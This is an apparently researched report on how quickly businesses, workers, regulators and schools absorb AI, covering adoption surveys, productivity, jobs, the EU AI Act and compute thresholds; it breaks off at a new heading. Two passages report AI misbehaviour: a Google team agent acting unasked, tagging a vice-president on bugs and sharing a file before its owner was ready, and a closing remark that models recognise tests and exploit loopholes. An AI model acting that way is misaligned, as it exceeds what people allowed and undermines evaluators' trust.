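The strongest reason to expect a shorter lag this time is that most of the infrastructure already exists. A firm can use a chatbot with the computers and internet connection it already has, without needing a new building. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) adds that new models can replace old ones quickly. On OpenRouter, a service where software developers buy access to models, almost all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the latest version within two months.

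Those developers had already built software around AI. For them, a new model is like a better motor in a factory that already has a motor on every machine. A firm that has done this work can benefit from the next jump in capability much sooner than one that has not. Other firms are like the factory owners who replaced a steam engine but kept the shafts.

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, suggests that most organisations are still in that position. It observes that people mainly use AI to speed up single tasks within procedures designed for humans. A report that takes an hour to write instead of a day still waits a week for approval. To rebuild the whole procedure, a firm needs machine-readable data, rules about what an AI agent may do on its own, and clarity about who is liable when the agent gets something wrong.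 Managers can often avoid this work by making small improvements to existing procedures, which is safer in the short run. Kristina McElheran likewise says that "AI isn't plug-and-play" in an article by MIT Sloan.

### Fast uptake and slow payoff

People have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and telephones about six. Later technologies spread faster, and Epoch AI extended that trend to estimate that a new product in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of Americans. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

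The comparison has several limits, some of which Epoch AI points out. The older figures count households that owned or had access to a technology, while the ChatGPT figures count individuals who used it in a given week. Epoch AI had to estimate the number of American users from website traffic. The starting date is also debatable, though counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 would add only two years.

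The largest difference may be the price. A family had to buy a telephone or have its house wired, but anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free. In April 2025, about 95% of its users did not pay for it, and most of them used models well below the best available.

Epoch AI's figures are good evidence that early adoption is fast, but much weaker evidence about the payoff. American factories had already switched half their power to electricity by 1919, when the great rise in productivity was only beginning. A survey of motors that year would not have shown that most of the benefits were still to come.

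### Could AI do some of the reorganising?

Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system might help to redesign the workplace that adopts it. It could convert old records, write software to connect incompatible systems and draft new procedures. AI can also translate large old programs into newer programming languages, removing a common obstacle to reorganisation. Rothschild and colleagues see the first signs of thorough redesign in programming, where AI agents now plan and write code while people decide what to build and edit the result.

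How much time this saves depends on how much of the reorganisation is technical. In the J-curve example, the redesign took three years. If two of those years were technical work that AI could do almost instantly, the firm would lose 5 instead of 15 and break even during the second year. If only one year were technical, it would lose 10 and break even early in the fourth. The remaining time would go on tasks such as negotiating with staff, getting regulators' approval and learning to trust the new system. AI can help people prepare for some of these, but they still have to agree to the change themselves.

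David saw another obstacle, which AI does not obviously remove. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his 1990 paper, he pointed out that a firm's ways of handling information don't wear out as buildings do. A bad approval process can last indefinitely, whereas an old steam-powered mill eventually had to be replaced, which gave its owner a chance to start again.

Competition may supply the pressure instead. Rothschild and colleagues expect that a new firm with no old systems to protect will eventually show that a rebuilt way of working is better, and that others will have to follow quickly. The finding that AI helped younger factories more than older ones fits this. If they are right, the lag could be short in software or online retail, where a rival can start with little capital. It should be longer in schools, courts and public hospitals, which have few such rivals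 and must keep running while they change.

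## How much of today's AI have businesses and workers absorbed?

The share of businesses that use AI is about a quarter, more than two-thirds or nearly nine in ten, depending on the 2026 survey. The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Using AI at all is only the shallowest form of absorption. A firm that uses AI may use it very little. Even if it uses AI heavily, it may not reorganise any work, and reorganising work may not help it produce or earn more.

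### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau has the largest sample. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. In early November 2025, 17.3% said yes. By late September 2026, 24.6% did, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaged over six successive surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

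Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which a manager might not apply to a chatbot that drafts emails. In September 2025 a chart from the investment firm Apollo showed a small dip in large firms' answers to this narrow question, from about 14% to 12%, which looked like a stall in adoption. When the bureau asked a broader question, about 30% of large firms said yes by February 2026, and about 40% by October. The new wording probably explains most of the jump to 30%, but it can't explain the later rise to 40%.

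In October 2026, following a presidential order, the bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The bureau explains in the question that this used to be called AI, but the new term could still affect the answers.

Other organisations get very different figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The figure was 89% in the consultancy McKinsey's global survey, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues report in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts firms with at least ten employees, while the polling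 company Gallup surveys workers instead of firms.

| Source | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | At least one of several listed AI technologies | 20% (2025) |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | US businesses, from Ramp's payment records | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
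| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, as described by executives | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |
| Gallup | US employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in firm size. The Census Bureau counts a café with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one business each. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each, one has 910, and only that one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, puts actual AI use in the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

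By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenues above $1 billion, where regular use by a single department is enough for a yes. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI are probably also more interested in it than most. Ramp's customers may also be early adopters, as Epoch AI warned when it used the company's records in 2025. The Census figure is therefore the best guide to the typical business, but a poor guide to the typical worker, who is more likely to work for a large business.

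### How much people use it

More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their total output would rise by less than 4%. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), only 16% of American employees said they used AI every day.

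OpenAI found that heavy users of ChatGPT use seven times as much reasoning as typical users, which gives some idea of how uneven this use is. Part of the gap comes from harder questions, since the heavy users also used almost three times as much reasoning per message. OpenAI also says its own employees use 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. But its employees have unusual jobs, and the figure compares an average with a median. A few extremely heavy users can raise an average a lot.

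A simpler measure is whether people have tried the main features. Among employees who used their company's ChatGPT subscription in a given month, 19% had never used it to analyse data and 14% had never used a reasoning model. Among people who used ChatGPT daily, those figures were 3% and 1%, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap*. So the employees who have never used these features are mostly occasional users. People who used AI for about seven kinds of task also reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for four. But some jobs contain more work that AI can do, so this doesn't show that a given worker would save more time by using AI for more kinds of task.

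Heavier use mainly benefits OpenAI, as heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out. OpenAI sells computing power, and its *AI for human agency* equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power. The overhang report also advertises a programme of AI services for governments.

### How many have reorganised their work

In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents whose organisations use AI said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Scaling means taking a tool beyond experiments and pilots, so a company that gave all its employees a chatbot and changed nothing else would count.

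Fewer companies have changed how the work is done. McKinsey classed respondents as "high performers" if they said AI had brought significant value and contributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. High performers make up 6% of respondents, which implies that about 28% of all organisations using AI have fundamentally redesigned workflows.

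McKinsey concludes that redesigning work is one of the things that distinguish successful companies. That fits the history of the electric factory, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The survey included only 92 high performers, all of whom judged their own success, and a company already benefiting from AI has more money and more reason to redesign its work. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work.

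### Profits and productivity

Thirty-seven percent of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Between the two surveys, METR's estimate of the leading models' time horizon rose from about two hours to about twelve. If weak models had been the main obstacle for companies, we would expect more of them to report profit from AI.

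Yotzov and colleagues found an even smaller effect. About nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4% (less than half a percentage point a year), raise output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

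None of this proves that AI has had no effect. An executive would struggle to notice a 1% change in productivity among the other things that affect a firm over three years. Profit is a particularly awkward measure because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. If every accountancy firm can do an audit in half the time, fees may fall and profits may stay the same, even though productivity has doubled. Firms still reorganising could also be in the dip of the productivity J-curve.

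National statistics are consistent with what the executives said. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. But that increase came from investment in AI, and would have happened even if nobody had yet found a good use for the data centres.

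### Why individual gains do not add up

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of people who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Some may be wrong, like the experienced programmers in the 2025 trial who thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. But controlled studies have also found real gains. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a summary of research for a British technology company, cites customer-support staff who resolved 14% more queries an hour with an AI assistant, and professionals who finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster. It finds that such gains shrink at each step from task to job to organisation to economy.

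In *The Organizational AI Gap*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but company-wide productivity has not taken off. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. They also intrude on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments, which the executives say leads to infighting, and nobody knows how to coordinate the work or train everyone else.

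Mollick attributes this to AI still being a "single-player" technology. One person works with one AI or directs several agents, and colleagues don't benefit from what that person has learned or set up, even at a company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI.

These teams may be too small for their gains to show up in a company's accounts. If a company of 10,000 has three such teams of three people, and each team does ten times its former work, the company's total output rises by 0.8%. At a hundred times, it would rise by almost 9%, which would surely be visible in the accounts. Either gains of that size are very rare, or they apply only to particular projects and not to everything a team does in a year. Mollick's account relies on what executives told him about companies that were already keen on AI, so it is better evidence of the friction than of the numbers.

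### An AI agent on more than 20 teams

A whole team can share an AI agent, rather than each member using AI alone. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 teams at Google shared their chats and documents with an agent for five months. The agent had its own account and could schedule meetings, file software bugs, summarise discussions and answer questions. It could also act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, deliberately including both fans and critics.

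The agent was sometimes very useful, and one person called it a lifesaver. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

The agent caused trouble when it lacked knowledge that colleagues take for granted. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted abandoned notes as if they were policy. One morning, developers found many comments from the agent about "contradictions" that were only differences between drafts, and they lost time dealing with them. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When one participant told teammates that a poster was going well, the agent promptly gave them the file, although the participant wasn't ready to show it.

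Some of the drawbacks were harder to notice. One participant described asking for help in a group chat and getting an unhelpful reply from the agent, which led colleagues to assume that someone was dealing with the problem. Others felt watched and moved sensitive conversations about hiring to chats that the agent couldn't read. A team can therefore cooperate less even while each member finds the agent useful.

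Several teams treated the agent like a new employee, starting it on low-risk tasks inside the team and giving it more freedom as they came to trust it. Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach. They also want software that clearly marks an agent's actions and lets people undo them, because current tools are designed for editors who can explain their changes.

The study looked at how people reacted to the agent and didn't measure how much work it did. Mollick cites it and says the agent got a lot done, but the researchers cannot say whether the agent saved more time than it took. Eleven of the 17 people interviewed were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less, so some of the problems may have been early ones that would go away with use. The study is still useful evidence about the lag, because even a technology company with plenty of engineers had to work out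 basics such as who could give the agent orders.

### Software as a test case

Programming is the best place to look for the effects of AI, because AI became good at it early and programmers already work on computers. With AI coding tools, developers write over three times as much code as before, according to the Productivity Institute. Their releases have risen by only 30%, since people must still review and test the code before releasing it.

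A 30% gain is about what one would expect if writing code had been a third of the work. Suppose a release used to take 100 days, with 35 spent writing code and 65 on everything else. If writing the code now takes a third as long, the release takes about 77 days, and the team can produce 30% more releases a year. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be only 54%. To gain much more, the team would have to shorten the other 65 days by changing how it tests and approves software. However, the amount of code is only a rough measure of speed, because AI may write longer programs for the same job.

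Counting releases may also miss some of what AI makes possible. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. When a hospital writes software for its own staff, for example, people outside don't see a new product.

Even with coding agents, most companies are still at an early stage. Only about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling them, though the share was 31% at the largest companies. Cost is becoming an obstacle for the heaviest users. High performers were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents because of running costs.

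Job advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and the charity Girls Who Code, reported in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI could have caused both changes by doing the simple programming and making people who can check its work more valuable. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and would probably have advertised fewer junior jobs anyway. Coding agents were also much weaker for most of those four years, so they are unlikely to have caused the early part of the fall.

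### How many jobs has AI cost?

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, but would have been 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had stopped hiring, but mostly had not laid people off.

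The 1.5 million is the gap between a projection and what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation. The decline began in April 2023, and five months later only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Even allowing for the question's narrow wording, so little use could hardly have caused a national fall in white-collar jobs so soon.

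The report's figures for entry-level jobs are better evidence, because they allow a comparison between industries that use AI widely and the wider economy. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower than usual in those industries and almost unchanged in the wider economy. The drop is small. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of advertisements in those industries, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The industries that use AI most may also have hired most heavily in the pandemic, which could explain some of the drop.

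A larger effect appears among the youngest workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford examined payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) reports that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI were losing out mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them. A Stanford study from August 2026 put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in such jobs about 19% below the expected level, according to Faisal's *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026).

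*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It found no effect on employment, but real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% since 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the others, and the loss was greatest among the lowest paid. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages. However, low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, which could produce a similar pattern without AI.

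The two results on employment could both be right. If 22- to 25-year-olds held 8% of the jobs in an occupation and lost 19% of those jobs, the occupation's total employment would fall by only about 1.5%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss.

Surveys of employers also show that AI has had little overall effect on employment. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, and 2.3% said AI had increased it. The rest reported no change. Two years earlier, 2.6% had reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase, although only about 5% of businesses were using AI at the time. It's unlikely that all of them had already changed their staffing because of AI, so some of these answers are probably mistakes, and differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to be meaningful.

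Layoffs that companies blame on AI are fairly rare. The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 in the United States since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Faisal points out that the bank has not shown how it calculated the figure. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales. Goldman weighs these losses against 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), but those jobs depend on the investment boom and may end with it.

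The best-supported conclusion is that AI has made it harder for some young people to get office jobs, particularly in software, but has had little effect so far on total employment. Nobody knows how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI, and it could be a small fraction.

### Could the job losses come later?

Employers have predicted more job cuts from AI than they have made. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had done so. Yet 39% now expect a reduction over the next year. These forecasts deserve some scepticism, and so may those of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who report little effect from AI over the past three years but expect more over the next three.

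Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven eventually. It thinks these losses are only delayed, because companies have tended to wait for recessions to make the layoffs that automation allows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, while sceptics think bosses keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

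If Goldman is right, when the job losses come depends more on the economy than on progress in AI. They could even come during a plateau, because an investment stall severe enough to slow AI research might also cause a recession, and companies would then replace workers with models they had been using for years.

### If development stopped today

Mollick has argued that existing models would keep changing work for five years or more even if nobody developed better ones. A rough calculation from the Census figures gives a similar timescale. If the share of American businesses using AI followed an S-curve ending at 100%, and kept to the pace of the eleven months to September 2026, it would reach 50% around the end of 2028 and 80% in the autumn of 2031. If it rose in a straight line, it would reach 80% in 2033.

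These dates are very uncertain because they come from two measurements and an assumed ceiling. In 2025, Epoch AI fitted a similar curve to Ramp's payment records and projected that about 80% of businesses would be using AI by 2028. But all these dates are for businesses using AI at all, and redesigning their work around it would take longer. In McKinsey's survey, most organisations that already use AI have not yet done that redesign.

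One good objection to Mollick's claim is that adoption grew while the models were improving quickly, and some firms may have started using AI only because new models could do something the old ones could not. If improvement stopped, other firms like these would have no new reason to start. Some of the obstacles are also faults in the models. An agent that can't tell a draft from a final version still won't be able to in 2031 unless someone improves it. Companies could work around such faults, for example by restricting which files an agent can read, but they would lose some of the benefit.

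The flat profit figures support Mollick, however. Companies got much better models between 2025 and 2026, but the share reporting a profit from AI did not grow. Most of them probably lacked something other than a better model. A freeze would also make redesign less risky, because managers would know that next year's models wouldn't make it obsolete. Existing models could therefore probably bring years of further change, though the figure of five years is arbitrary.

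The adoption lag itself is much harder to measure, because the published figures combine the use of older and newer AI. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and in most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues studied, it had made no visible difference to productivity. That suggests a lag of more than four years for the typical business. But the AI of 2022 could do little of what agents do now, so a firm that began using coding agents in 2026 has had only months to adapt.

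To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time and record when each one started using a particular kind of AI, what the firm changed and how that affected its output. The Census Bureau already surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks, so it is well placed to do this if it keeps its question the same.

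## Can regulators and public services keep up?

A company can try AI in one department and drop it if it fails, but a law applies to everyone at once, usually takes years to write, and is hard to repeal. As a result, technology changes faster than the rules for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

Writing rules earlier creates a different problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many firms and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

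Evidence about AI also goes out of date unusually quickly. Crash statistics for the cars of 1960 were still useful in 1965, but a study of a chatbot may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had ever used a language model. The draft regulated AI according to what people used it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

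A model with many possible uses did not fit this scheme. National governments agreed their version of the law on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. It mentioned general-purpose AI but left most details for later. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023, and the final text kept a version of them, although France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules. Models posing "systemic risks", for example to public security, must meet extra requirements such as evaluation and risk assessment (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses.

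The table shows the Act's progress and OpenAI's leading model at each date. The dates from August 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 changes.

| Date | Stage of the law | OpenAI's leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| 6 December 2022 | Governments agree their position | GPT-3.5 |
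| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | o1 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | o3 (GPT-5 came five days later) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for making sexual deepfakes applies | GPT-6.2 Astra |
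| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | Not yet known |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products apply | Not yet known |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both came out between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the day the Commission could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models. A third numbered generation has come out since, and the main duties for high-risk systems are still a year away. Version numbers are partly marketing, but METR's measurements show a similar change. METR originally estimated GPT-3's time horizon at about nine seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6's is 12 hours, almost 5,000 times as long.

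Some parts of the law aged better than others. A rule about software that sorts job applications makes as much sense for GPT-6 as for GPT-3, because it concerns what the software does to applicants. Rules about the models themselves are more likely to become outdated as the technology changes.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a postponement means they will now apply 79 months after the Commission proposed them. Negotiating the law and bringing it into force took 39 of those months, or about half. The planned transition was 24 months, and the postponement added 16, about a fifth of the total.

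Late technical standards were the most concrete reason for the postponement. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, and standards turn them into detailed instructions. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023, seven months before legislators settled the text of the Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the original deadline was April 2025. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, the month when companies were due to start complying.

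The standards for the EU AI Act were the first of their kind. Participants from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts were new to writing standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if it had already passed a public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary. The two bodies adopted a standard on quality management in July 2026, and it took effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission reviews each standard before companies can rely on it for legal protection, according to its *General FAQ*.

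Member states were also late to choose the bodies that would enforce the rules and approve the organisations that inspect AI systems. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another 12 had done so only partly or had only made plans, and six had designated none. All 27 had named authorities to protect fundamental rights, but they could mostly list existing bodies for that.

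*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that legislators gave both of these reasons for the postponement. But the EU was also under pressure to make its companies more competitive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) traces the amending law partly to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which criticised excessive regulation. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical.

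In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems should start six months after it confirmed that standards or similar aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the national governments dropped this condition and fixed the start date at 2 December 2027. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had asked for fixed dates, while SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards.

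This difference allows a rough estimate of what caused the 16-month delay. If the Commission could have confirmed at the end of 2026 that enough standards were ready, the duties would have applied from the middle of 2027 under its own proposal, about 11 months late. The remaining five months would then come from choosing a fixed date. However, CEN and CENELEC had expected only the first standards by the end of 2026, so the standards could easily account for the whole delay. The missing authorities may not have added to it, because they were late at the same time, but without them the duties would have been hard to enforce in two-thirds of member states.

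The postponement took effect only six days before the high-risk duties would have begun, and until then companies could not be certain whether they would have to meet the original deadline. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

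The amending law also moved AI in machinery from the Act's own high-risk rules to rules for the machinery sector, a change that late standards can't explain. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not written for AI that sets the pace of work or monitors workers. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wanted legislators to separate the urgent delay from these larger questions, though it hoped for deeper reform.

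### Britain and the United States

Britain has put off writing a general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own sectors. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

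Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

An international agreement would make it harder for developers to avoid strict rules by moving abroad, but waiting for other governments to agree would delay British law. If the G20 reached an agreement at the end of 2027 and a bill followed, Parliament would begin debating it five years after ChatGPT appeared. American support is also doubtful. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international AI regulation because it might hold back innovation, although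 22 countries support a new international body to monitor AI safety.

The United States has moved faster, but its federal rules have been easy to reverse. In October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

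One of those states, California, had shown that a legislature can act quickly if the law is narrow. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect less than a year after it was introduced, partly because legislators had already debated a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The most recent federal commitments are vaguer. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, so developers and regulators have no text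 to apply.

### Schools change course faster than researchers can test

Schools can act without waiting for a new law. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the block in May. Los Angeles launched its own chatbot for students in March 2024, but switched it off within months because the company that built it had run into financial trouble.

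Both districts, the largest in the country, announced new limits in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reports that New York banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The districts had reacted quickly each time, but they lacked good evidence about which policy would help students learn.

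That evidence is still scarce. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers (about 3%) could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Other kinds of research can be useful but can easily mislead a school. If students who use AI get better marks, for example, AI may have helped them, or stronger students may use it more. The review found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

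A good trial takes a long time compared with how long a model stays in use. Suppose researchers need six months to prepare one, ten months to run it over a school year, and eight months to analyse and publish it. If the leading models' time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, they will have grown about elevenfold by publication. At the faster pace measured since 2024, they will have grown about a hundredfold. These horizons are measured on software tasks, so a hundredfold increase doesn't mean the AI will be a hundred times better at teaching. But by publication, students will probably be using a different model from the one in the trial.

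Some findings about AI in schools should still hold after the models studied have been replaced. If students learn little because AI does their homework, a better model is unlikely to solve the problem. But a finding that one chatbot explains fractions badly could be out of date by the time it is published. Researchers can therefore help schools most by comparing ways of using AI rather than individual products.

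School districts could also collect evidence as they change their policies. Los Angeles, for instance, could lift its moratorium first in a randomly chosen group of schools and compare their results with the other schools' each term. A district that starts a ban everywhere on the same day can't make this comparison. Because students could still use AI at home, the trial would test the school's policy, which is what the district has to decide, rather than the effect of having no AI at all.

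### Rules that apply when models reach a threshold

Governments have tried several ways to keep rules up to date without passing a new law for each generation of AI. One is to write duties that apply only once a model is capable enough, so legislators don't have to predict when that will happen.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Before training begins, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so the rule is easy to apply.

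But negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, during the flat year after GPT-4, and methods have changed a lot since. Reasoning models gain some of their ability from compute used while answering, which the threshold does not count. Algorithms have also improved. If those improvements are equivalent to tripling compute each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer in December 2026 needs about one twenty-seventh of the compute to match a model from three years earlier. A model as capable as those that worried the negotiators could now fall far below the threshold.

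Testing capabilities directly would avoid this problem but create others. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability. People can also interpret a threshold differently, as Anthropic and Cotra did with the company's own AI-research threshold. A legal duty based on such a threshold would need an independent body to decide when a model had crossed it.

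### Review dates and sandboxes

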